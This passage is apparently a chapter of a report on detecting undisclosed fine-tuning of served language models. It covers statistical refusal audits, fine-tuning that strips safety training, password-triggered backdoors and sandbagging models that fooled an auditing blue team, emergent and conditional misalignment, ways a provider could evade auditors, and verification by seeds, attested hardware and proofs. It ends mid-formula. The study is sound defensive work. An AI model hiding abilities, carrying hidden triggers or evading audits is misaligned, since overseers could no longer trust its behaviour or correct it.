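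Refusals can also come from a separate filter that checks requests before the model answers them, or checks the answers afterwards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) chose Claude Sonnet 4 for their safety research because the safeguards Anthropic had deployed with the stronger Claude Opus 4 led to refusals on chemical, biological and nuclear topics. A customer usually can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. A provider could remove a model's safety training, keep the filter, and still refuse about as many requests on a standard list as before. A provider that loosened an overcautious filter would refuse fewer requests on the same list without changing the model. An auditor who only wants to know whether the service is safe may not care which part of it refuses, but a filter covers only the requests it detects.

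Scores also depend on the choice of judge and list. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scored replies from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. After malicious tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 with one automatic judge and 0.76 with another. Scores on *TamperBench*'s main list correlated at only 0.54 with scores on the list by Qi and colleagues. A low score also doesn't always mean that a model is safe. Before any tampering, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 0.31 and the chat version 0.64, probably because the base version is bad at following instructions of any kind.

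Most of these problems go away if the auditor keeps the list, judge, system prompt and settings fixed and compares the service with its earlier record. A hidden system prompt or a changed filter could still explain a difference.

### How easily fine-tuning weakens safety

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and its harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. An auditor could detect a change that large with ten requests instead of 75. If two or more harmful replies raised the alarm, the false-alarm rate would be about 1%, and the test would almost never miss the change.

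Ordinary data did less damage, but still a lot. One pass through the Alpaca collection raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. By the formula above, an auditor would need about 33 requests a side to detect a change of that size. Safety declined more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, both in GPT-3.5 Turbo and in the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. An auditor with a small budget might concentrate on those four categories.

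TamperBench shows that the problem persists in newer open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless data, to 21 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. For each combination, they searched through 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. Every model's highest harmfulness score was above 0.74. In smaller experiments, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.88, so these larger models were no safer.

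The cap on lost ability matters to an auditor because it means a model can lose its safety training and still do nearly as well on a benchmark. Without the cap, some of the most compliant models were of little use. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score, for instance, fell from 59% to 18%.

Training methods meant to make safety survive later fine-tuning mostly didn't work. None of the seven methods tested on each of three models withstood all the tampering while preserving the model's abilities. One reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, to an average of 0.35 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But that figure comes from the most damaging settings the search found, and a developer who isn't looking for them would probably increase harmfulness less.

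### An AI agent as the auditor

Egler and colleagues used an AI agent instead of a fixed list, which made it possible to follow up on suspicious answers. They ran over 1,400 audits of 13 models, all fine-tuned from OpenAI models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Eight had been fine-tuned using attacks from the research literature, and five on data the researchers classed as benign. In each audit, Claude Sonnet 4 investigated one model with a given set of tools and then gave it a risk score from 0 to 10.

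With all its tools, including access to the fine-tuning data, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Someone outside the provider would almost never have that data. The first two rows of the table are much closer to an outsider's situation.

| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Its own questions to the models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| The fixed list of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.761 |
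| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 0.811 |

Even in those two rows, the agent could compare the fine-tuned model with the original, which a customer can't do when the developer of a closed model has quietly replaced it.

Free questioning did so badly because the researchers had chosen attacks for being hard to detect. Several of the models behaved normally until a request took a particular form, such as containing a secret code the attacker had trained the model to respond to. An agent could work out the form from the training data, but without that data it had no reason to try it. The fixed list caught some cruder changes, but nothing in it matched the hidden conditions either.

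The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain. It comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of benign models, and those audits covered only five models, 20 times each. Even if the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would be consistent with a true rate above 5%. Allowing no false alarms reduced the detection rate with all tools from 56.2% to 6.2%, so most of the headline result depends on a single audit.

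Some of the high scores for benign models were arguably correct. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. A persistent agent can also persuade an unmodified model to give a harmful answer, which shows only the agent's skill at persuasion. Detection with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4% when another agent reviewed ten audits of the same model before doing its own, but those agents could read the training data.

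A basic audit cost about a dollar. Much stronger models than Claude Sonnet 4 have come out since, and an agent built on one would probably detect more, though it would still have to try the right kind of request.

### What 1,000 clean replies show

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 requests and gets no harmful reply. The true rate of harmful replies, $p$, needn't be zero, but it can't be very high, because the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent requests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

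$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,000 requests, the limit is 0.3%. A service that answers a million similar requests a day could therefore be giving up to 3,000 harmful replies. The auditor would need three million clean replies to lower the limit to one in a million.

Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and advises readers of a trial with no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The judge's thoroughness matters here too, because if it overlooks half of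 all harmful replies, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

The rule also assumes that the auditor's requests resemble the ones that matter, which is false when harmful replies depend on a deliberately chosen trigger. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless three made-up words followed them. Its harmfulness rate was 63.3% with the words and 4.2% without them. The unmodified model's rate was 1.8% on the same requests without the words. The two lower rates work out at 14 harmful replies for the trained model and 6 for the unmodified one, a difference that isn't significant at the 5% level in a simple comparison.

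Random guessing will almost certainly miss such a trigger. If the trigger were three words in order from a list of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possibilities, and a million guesses would have about a 1 in 125 million chance of including the right one. If the model gave 1,000 clean replies to ordinary requests, the 0.3% limit would hold only for requests of that kind, and anyone who knew the trigger could still use it every time. Some kinds of backdoor have been proved, under cryptographic assumptions, to be impossible to find with any feasible number of queries.

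### Conditions that nobody chose

Not every hidden condition is a secret password. Some arise by accident, and an auditor has a better chance of guessing those.

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling users it was insecure, and the model went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), such a model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so counting refusals may miss the problem. The same paper cites earlier work in which a LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

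In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when only part of the training data is bad, as it would be in most real accidents. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions about everyday matters, asked 100 times each, and it scored the same as the original on a test of truthfulness. But when the researchers reworded the questions to mention the sea, it sometimes gave misaligned answers. It did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. For the other two questions whose results the paper highlights, the rates were 4.3% and 1.4%.

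The format of a request can also trigger misaligned answers. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers laid out like code, although the questions still had nothing to do with programming. A model trained only on insecure code, then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, appeared aligned on the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the code-style prompt, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

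The fish example shows how much a good guess about the subject can reduce the number of requests an auditor needs. Suppose one request in 1,000 mentions the sea, and the model misbehaves on 8.7% of those. An auditor who samples requests at random needs about 34,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad reply, while an auditor who asks only about the sea needs about 33.

It therefore helps to vary the subject and format of the tests, starting with whatever the provider might have trained on. For the model secretly fine-tuned on court judgments, that would mean putting the standard questions into legal settings. Customers should also test with their own system prompts. Some developers try to limit the effects of bad training data by adding a system prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code in this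 way could misbehave under prompts as innocent as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model.

Accidental conditions also make it harder to say which models are benign. The auditing-agent study by Egler and colleagues counted a model trained on insecure code as one of its five benign models, because earlier tests had found no broad misalignment from that dataset, in which users explicitly request the code for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues asked models trained on the same dataset questions framed as class material, and GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Egler and colleagues used GPT-4o, so their label is probably right. An auditor who asked only the standard questions would have cleared both models.

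### Outside testing against inspection

Replies reveal little about hidden conditions, but access to the model itself might reveal more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, investigated this with researchers from Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes their contest between two teams. The contest concerned sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test, rather than lost refusals. The detection problem is much the same, because in both cases the model behaves one way under test and another way when some condition holds.

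A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the blue team, which had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. The blue team could read transcripts, try any prompt and examine the models' internal activations, but could not train them.

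The blue team classified one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would have got 2.5 right on average. It caught the sandbagger Oak, but it suspected all three harmless models and missed Cedar, a sandbagger that the red team had trained to imitate a much smaller model. The team's report named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. In another 80 hours, this time with permission to train the models, the team got two right. It caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but missed Oak.

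The methods available to an outsider were the least reliable. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. It also tried more than a dozen system prompts, expecting some to bring out hidden ability, but two harmless models improved more than Cedar did.

Inspecting the models' internals worked better, but not well enough for the team to trust it. The investigators used probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise the activations a model has when it follows an instruction to be dishonest. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tasks, more consistently than any other model's. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, and the probes didn't work on Oak at all. The team used transcripts, prompts and probes together, so there is no separate score for inspection. Taylor and colleagues think relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions.

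Training was the most effective method. Both sandbaggers recovered their full performance on a task after fine-tuning on a single correct solution to it. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak during the game and confirmed the result only afterward. Harmless models sometimes improved too, one by ten percentage points on science questions, so improvement after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

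An ordinary provider may not try as hard to avoid detection as the red team did. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the blue team spent 40 person-hours, caught one of two sandbaggers from transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and made no false accusations. Taylor and colleagues point out that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates.

One of the blue team's mistakes was to put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. Yew was a harmless copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, padded with layers that do nothing. The team had the genuine Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a trusted reference, but still suspected Yew, largely because it had expected a more capable model. The rules forbade the team from working out which model each one came from. Without that rule, an equality test would probably have shown in an afternoon that Yew matched the reference.

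An auditor without access to the weights could still try the single-example method if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model through an API, as OpenAI did for Qi and colleagues. The auditor would then have to trust that the provider fine-tunes the same model it serves to everyone else.

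## What can a provider that expects tests conceal?

An auditor can test only the replies it receives, but usually wants to know what everyone receives. A provider that expects tests could exploit the difference. The worry amounts to a short argument:

1. The auditor sees only the replies to its own requests.
2. The provider can answer those requests differently from other people's.
3. So a passed test doesn't show what other people receive.

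Better statistics can't answer this argument, because even a test with perfect power covers only the replies the auditor received. Testing is still useful when a provider has changed the model for everyone, by accident or to save money, because the auditor then gets the changed model too and a sensitive enough test will detect it. The argument matters when the provider has both a reason and a way to treat the auditor differently.

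### Serving some requests differently

Providers can treat some requests differently from others. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set up a classifier to detect requests about developing frontier language models, and planned to weaken the answers without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes the system card, Anthropic's safety disclosures for the model, as saying that the methods could include "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". A steering vector is a list of numbers that the software adds to a model's internal activations as it runs. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a family of methods, including LoRA, that need relatively little compute.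 Some people who asked for Fable could therefore have received replies from a fine-tuned variant without being told.

Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though only in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and it wasn't trying to fool auditors. But the same method would work for other purposes. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a company could target hidden changes at one political party or even one person, then quickly withdraw them, and that outsiders would find this very hard to notice.

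An auditor who randomly sampled ordinary traffic would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one that Fable's classifier was meant to catch.

### Ordinary prompts and ordinary accounts

A provider can treat an auditor differently only if it recognises the auditor's requests. Well-known benchmark questions are easy to recognise, so they are a poor choice for an audit. Cai and colleagues consider a provider that answers recognised test questions with the promised model and everything else with a cheaper one, and conclude that tests built on fixed, public prompts offer no protection against it. Wu and colleagues note in their review of related work that models can also be tuned to pass known identification tests.

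The auditor's best response is to send queries that look like a customer's. The rank-based uniformity test was designed to do this, though it gives up some sensitivity. Border inputs detect much smaller changes, but a provider can recognize them more easily because few customers repeatedly send a one-token prompt at temperature zero.

An auditor's choice of accounts matters as much as its choice of prompts. Wu and colleagues tested relays through accounts that anyone could register, but they sent every request from the United States and note that their results describe the service in one region. If a provider gave an altered model to a random 5% of accounts, an auditor would need 59 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one received it. If the provider chose the accounts by profession or employer, the auditor might open hundreds without getting one in the affected group.

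### Replies donated by users

The first premise fails if other people hand over the replies they received. Their requests weren't part of any test when the provider answered them, so they needed no careful disguise.

Donated replies are hard to interpret, though. The auditor usually has only one per prompt and may not know the settings or the earlier conversation. People are also more likely to donate a strange reply than a dull one, which would make an honest provider look bad. Asking donors in advance for everything they receive in a particular week would reduce that bias but expose more of their private conversations.

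An auditor could use donations to test the second premise by resending each donor's prompt and conversation history several times through the auditor's own account. If donors and auditor get the same service, the donated replies should rank evenly among the auditor's own, as in Tian's Lineup test. Unlike the other tests, this one could catch a provider that gives auditors special treatment, and it needs no weights, so it would work on a closed model. It would miss a change the provider made for everyone, and it could raise false alarms if the service remembers facts about each user or is trying out a new system prompt on some of them.

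### The cost of being caught

A provider may be able to deceive auditors but decide that the risk of exposure is too great. The reaction to Fable's hidden limits suggests that exposure can be damaging. Researchers, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety, objected within hours of the release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Goldman reports that by the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the release.

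This case shows how much exposure can harm a provider, but the critics had learned of the policy from Anthropic's own document, not by testing replies. A provider weighing that harm will multiply it by the chance of being exposed, so concern for reputation can't make up for a test with almost no power. That concern also deters some providers, such as the anonymous resellers that Zhang and colleagues found, much less than others.

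Employees can raise the chance of exposure without any test. Forethought proposes that AI companies publicly promise not to use undisclosed conditional changes, so that an employee who discovers one has a clear breach to report.

### Why a small share of substitutes is hard to detect

A provider doesn't have to recognise auditors if it gives everyone the substitute only some of the time. Suppose a share $q$ of replies comes from another model with distribution $R$, and the rest come from the promised model with distribution $P$. Customers then receive the mixture

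$$Q = (1-q)P + qR$$

Model Equality Testing measures the distance between $P$ and $Q$ from average similarities between replies. Cai and colleagues, like most statisticians, write this quantity as a square, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$. Let $a$ be the average similarity between two replies from $P$, $b$ between two from $R$, and $c$ between one from each. Two replies drawn from the mixture have average similarity

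$$(1-q)^2 a + 2q(1-q)c + q^2 b$$

and a reply from $P$ compared with one from the mixture has average similarity $(1-q)a + qc$. Adding the two within-side averages and subtracting twice the cross average gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = q^2(a + b - 2c) = q^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R)$$

If the substitute answers 10% of requests, the distance is therefore 1% of what it would be if the substitute answered all of them. In the earlier example of three-word descriptions of the sea, a distance of 2 would shrink to 0.02.

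Even when both sides serve the same model, the estimated distance varies randomly around zero. This random error is inversely proportional to the number of replies per prompt, so detecting a distance 100 times smaller takes about 100 times as many replies. An audit that used 25 prompts with ten replies each would need 1,000 replies per prompt. Adding prompts instead is much less efficient because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. At ten replies per prompt, the auditor would need about 10,000 times as many prompts.

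Repeating each prompt many more times, the obvious remedy for partial substitution, is affordable. The most expensive audit by Gao and colleagues cost 93 cents, and a hundred times that is $93. The more serious problem is that a thousand copies of the same prompt look nothing like ordinary traffic, so the provider can recognise the auditor more easily.

Cai and colleagues measured the loss of power by mixing replies from two Llama models of 70 billion weights with replies from 8-bit versions of the same models. They used 25 Wikipedia prompts and a 5% false-alarm rate. When 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version, the test's power fell to about 5%, so it flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest provider. By the formula, the distance at that share is one twenty-fifth of the full distance. A 20% share of an unrelated model would be easier to detect, because an 8-bit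 copy is a very close substitute. For smaller models, the test usually had little power even when every reply came from the 8-bit version.

### Counting odd replies instead

Some of this loss comes from the choice of test. The total variation distance between the promised model and the mixture is $q$ times the distance between the promised model and the substitute. By the limit that Su and colleagues proved, every test needs at least ten times as many replies to guarantee the same power when $q$ is 10%. A test based on the squared distance needs a hundred times as many.

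Tests that look for individually odd replies can come much closer to the lower figure. Suppose the promised model gives an odd reply once in 1,000 requests, while half of the substitute's replies are odd. If the substitute answers 10% of requests, the auditor should see about ten odd replies in 200 requests instead of the usual 0.2. If it answers 1%, the auditor should see about 12 in 2,000 requests instead of two. A share ten times smaller therefore requires roughly ten times as many requests. API-TAIL counts odd replies, and it detected several kinds of 10% substitution that both equality tests missed.

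The advantage disappears when the substitute closely resembles the promised model. For example, the promised model might give an odd reply once in 1,000 requests, and the substitute twice. If the substitute answers 10% of requests, the auditor would need about 600,000 requests for an 80% chance of detecting it at a 5% false-alarm rate. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the promised model could easily be this similar, since almost every reply it gives is one the original might have given.

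### Backdoors that queries can't find

A developer can also build the condition into the model itself, rather than recognising requests at the server. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some conditions of this kind cannot be detected by any feasible test that uses queries.

Their theorem is about classifiers, and it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it. The theorem then states that for any training procedure, there is a way to produce a model $\tilde h$ with a backdoor that resembles the honestly trained model $h$. Someone with a secret key can slightly alter any input to make $\tilde h$ give a different answer. Yet for every auditor $A$ with a feasible amount of computing time, who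 can choose queries freely but can't see inside the model,

$$\left|\Pr[A \text{ raises the alarm on } \tilde h] - \Pr[A \text{ raises the alarm on } h]\right| \le \nu(n)$$

where $n$ is the length of the key and $\nu(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other power. In the vocabulary of testing, the power is practically equal to the false-alarm rate. The proof relies on digital signatures, so an auditor who could find a trigger could also forge a signature.

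The theorem doesn't show that fine-tuning is undetectable in general. It concerns a model that behaves almost exactly like the original unless somebody uses the key, while a provider that fine-tunes for a commercial purpose wants the model's everyday replies to change. The theorem also doesn't cover conditions that a model learns by accident, which can be easier to find. For example, after GPT-4o was trained on poisonous fish recipes, sea-related questions revealed its bad behaviour, and those questions were not hard to guess.

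Someone who inspected the model's internals could find the part of the general construction that checks for signatures. The same paper gives other constructions that stay hidden even from an auditor with the weights, but they apply only to particular training methods and need stronger assumptions. The theorem also does not help conceal a trigger after it has been used. If one affected conversation comes to light, anyone can send the same input again and see how the model responds.

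### Manipulation-proof auditing

A different line of theory asks how much a provider could change while keeping every answer it gave the auditor. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied this for classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions, such as approving loans. Their auditor wants to estimate a property $\mu$ of the model, for example the gap in approval rates between two groups. The auditor knows the class $H$ of models that the company might be using and asks about a set $S$ of applicants. If $h^*$ is the company's model and $\hat\mu$ the auditor's estimate, the audit is manipulation-proof to within $\varepsilon$ when

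$$|\mu(h) - \hat\mu| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } h \in H \text{ that agrees with } h^* \text{ on } S$$

The company could then switch to any other model in $H$ that gives the same answers on $S$, and the estimate would still be right to within $\varepsilon$.

The number of questions needed depends on $H$. Suppose a lender approves everyone above some income, and there are 1,000 income levels. The auditor can find the cutoff with ten questions, each halving the range where it could lie. The cutoff determines every other decision, so the lender can't change any of them without contradicting its answers. Now suppose the lender's model could be any rule, and there are 500 applicants in each of two groups. After the auditor has asked about 50 from each group and found equal approval rates, the lender could still approve all the remaining applicants in one group and reject all those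 in the other, creating a gap of up to 90 percentage points in either direction.

Language models are much closer to the second case. *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) proves that if a company's models can fit any data, no way of choosing questions beats picking them at random when estimating properties such as the approval gap. Its experiments confirm that models with greater capacity are harder to audit robustly. A language model with billions of weights has very high capacity, and an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of its possible prompts.

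*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proposes that auditors use knowledge of the right answers that the company doesn't have. A company that doctors its answers to look fair will sometimes have to give wrong ones, and an auditor who knows the truth can notice them. The paper also shows that this method fails if the auditor's knowledge comes from a public dataset, because the company can take the same data into account. Auditors of language models have the same reason to keep their test questions private. Knowing the right answers would be less useful for detecting undisclosed fine-tuning, however, because a fine-tuned model can be just as accurate as the original.

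### Checking replies under a shared random seed

Providers that want to be believed can offer more than outputs. One of the easiest options is to let the customer choose the random seed.

Rerunning a request and looking for an identical reply doesn't work. When Cai and colleagues tried this at temperature zero with two open-weight models and 100 prompts, the local replies never exactly matched those from the API services. *DiFR* describes Token-DiFR, a method that tolerates small differences. The verifier feeds the provider's reply through a trusted copy of the model and compares each token with the copy's choice at that position, so one disagreement doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

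Many servers pick tokens by adding random noise to the scores and taking the highest total. With a suitable kind of noise, called Gumbel noise, this gives exactly the softmax probabilities. If $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, $g_i$ is the noise that the seed produces for it and $T$ is the temperature, the verifier expects the token $\hat t$ with the largest value of $\ell_i + T g_i$. If the provider returned the token $t^*$, the gap is

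$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Here is an invented example with three candidate tokens and $T = 1$.

| Token | Score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grey" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "cold" | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| "deep" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The verifier expects "cold", even though "grey" has the highest score. The gap is 0 if the provider returned "cold", 0.4 if it returned "grey", and 1.7 if it returned "deep". Rounding can explain a tiny gap, but not one of 1.7. A test that compares distributions would accept any of the three words, since the model sometimes gives each of them.

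In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. Token-DiFR distinguished a 4-bit model from the original with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. The rank-based test often couldn't detect 8-bit weights at all, while Token-DiFR needs a few thousand tokens to detect changes that subtle. Its advantage shrinks when the verifier has to accept several kinds of hardware as honest. In that setting, it couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 for one of the three models until the score gave more weight to rare, large gaps. The experiments didn't include a fine-tuned model, but a fine-tune that moves the scores as much as quantization does should be about as easy to detect.

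Shared seeds also make selective serving less effective at hiding fine-tuning. A customer who chose the seed can save an ordinary reply and have someone check it months later, which makes donated replies much better evidence. When 300 tokens are enough to detect the change, the verifier can judge many replies individually, so mixing in replies from the declared model doesn't hide those from the fine-tuned one. For subtler changes, the verifier has to pool many replies, and those from the declared model dilute the signal again.

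The method requires the model's weights, a provider that accepts seeds, and knowledge of how the provider's software draws tokens. A customer can therefore check an open-weight model but not a closed one, though a closed model's developer can check its own servers. Temperature zero requires no seed, so customers can already spot-check open-weight models at that setting. *DiFR* warns that these checks don't show what the provider does at other temperatures.

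If the provider also sends a compressed record of the model's internal activations, detection needs even less text. A variant called Activation-DiFR identified 4-bit weights from two tokens. Such a record shows that the promised model processed the text, but not that it generated the text.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area designed to keep the computer's owner from reading or altering what is inside. The hardware signs a certificate, or attestation, identifying the code running there. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) explains how a customer uses this certificate. The provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the finished program. The customer checks that the certificate matches the fingerprint before sending an encrypted prompt, which only the sealed code can read. Public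 logs keep old certificates, so an auditor can check later what code ran on a given day.

The measurement can rule out fine-tuning only if it covers the weights as well as the code. Cai and colleagues note that providers would need to use open-source software and give customers a way to verify fingerprints of the weights.

The sealed environment adds little computing overhead. In one benchmark of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a single Nvidia H100 chip, it reduced output by 15.4% with one request at a time and by 2.9% with 64 requests at once. The delay before the first token rose by between 9% and 16%.

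The customer now has to trust the chip maker and the physical security of the machine. Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 protection covers, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. This matters more here than in most uses of the technology, because the suspected provider may have the machine in its own building.

Customers can already buy services of this kind from smaller companies such as NEAR AI and Venice, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Miller describes a campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only attested hardware. Leaking a prompt is a different failure from swapping a model, but the episode suggests that attested hardware doesn't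 secure everything around it.

### FlashProve

Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which doesn't reveal them but makes any later change detectable. For each reply, it then computes a proof that the committed weights produced those tokens. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or repeating the calculation.

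Until recently, proving inference cost far too much. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the best available proofs at thousands of times the cost of ordinary inference. In November 2026 Anthropic released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, built with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the motive for this work, describing judgments based on a model's output alone as unreliable.

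The tested model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The following figures are from *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), which takes most of them from the project's own performance guide. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives matching figures.

| Step | Who does it | Cost |
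|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | Provider, once | About 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Download the commitment | Customer, once | 6.5 MB |
| Prove the replies | Provider, in batches after serving them | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Check one proof | Customer, without a GPU | 18.78 MB and 17 to 21 seconds |

A request can have at most 1,024 tokens. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Few customers would pay for that much GPU time on every reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation because it checks samples instead of building a full proof.

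Because FlashProve can prove replies after they are sent, a provider could also prove just a random selection. Proving a reply takes 72 times as much GPU time as serving it, so proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the provider's GPU time. Suppose customers pick 30 replies at random after receiving them, and the provider has to prove each one. If 10% of all replies came from other weights, the chance of picking none of those is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. A statistical test would need hundreds or thousands of replies to do the same job, because it has to allow for honest variation and chance, which have practically no effect on whether a proof is valid. A light fine-tune would also be no harder to catch than a completely different model.

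The team used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to establish that the protocol is sound, but the software itself still needs checking. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

### Which weights, and whose replies?

Even a flawless proof shows only that a reply came from the committed weights. If the provider removed the model's safety training before publishing the commitment, every later proof would still be valid. Someone also has to show that the committed weights are those of a model people have reason to trust.

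An outside evaluator could demand proofs during the evaluation and publish the commitment they refer to. Customers would then know that a reply proved against the same commitment came from the weights the evaluator tested. However, the 1,024-token limit would exclude long tasks, including most evaluations of AI agents. A service with a million requests a day would also use up a commitment in about 16 days, and customers would need evidence that each new one was for the same weights as the last.

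Each proof also covers only the reply it comes with, so a provider could prove everything it sends to a regulator and nothing it sends to the public. Random selection solves this only if the people choosing can pick from all the traffic, and a provider that keeps the only complete log can leave requests out. If 0.03% of replies were affected, as Anthropic estimated for Fable, someone would have to request proofs for about 10,000 randomly chosen replies to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. But a customer who suspected a particular reply and could demand a proof for it would need only that one, because the provider couldn't produce the proof if it had used a fine-tuned variant.

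## What can regulators and contract partners use the tests for?

A regulator or customer who finds that a model has changed can act on the finding only if a rule or contract attaches consequences to the change. Each of the rules below depends on a specific fact beyond the undisclosed fine-tuning itself.

| Rule | What triggers the duty or power | What replies can reveal about it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on modified models | Someone else's fine-tuning used over a third of the original training compute | Nothing |
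| EU Code of Practice | A material change in what the model can do or tends to do | Often that something changed, and roughly when |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission lacks information, or is investigating a systemic risk | A reason to start asking |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | That the model changed, but not whether the law covers it |
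| White House accord | A deadline that six companies accepted | Nothing |

### Training compute can't be read from replies

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become a provider itself. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original. The company then has to document its changes and its new training data. The guidelines that set this threshold aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

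The guidelines, published by the European Commission (2025), offer two ways to estimate compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's architecture. A common formula of the second kind is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

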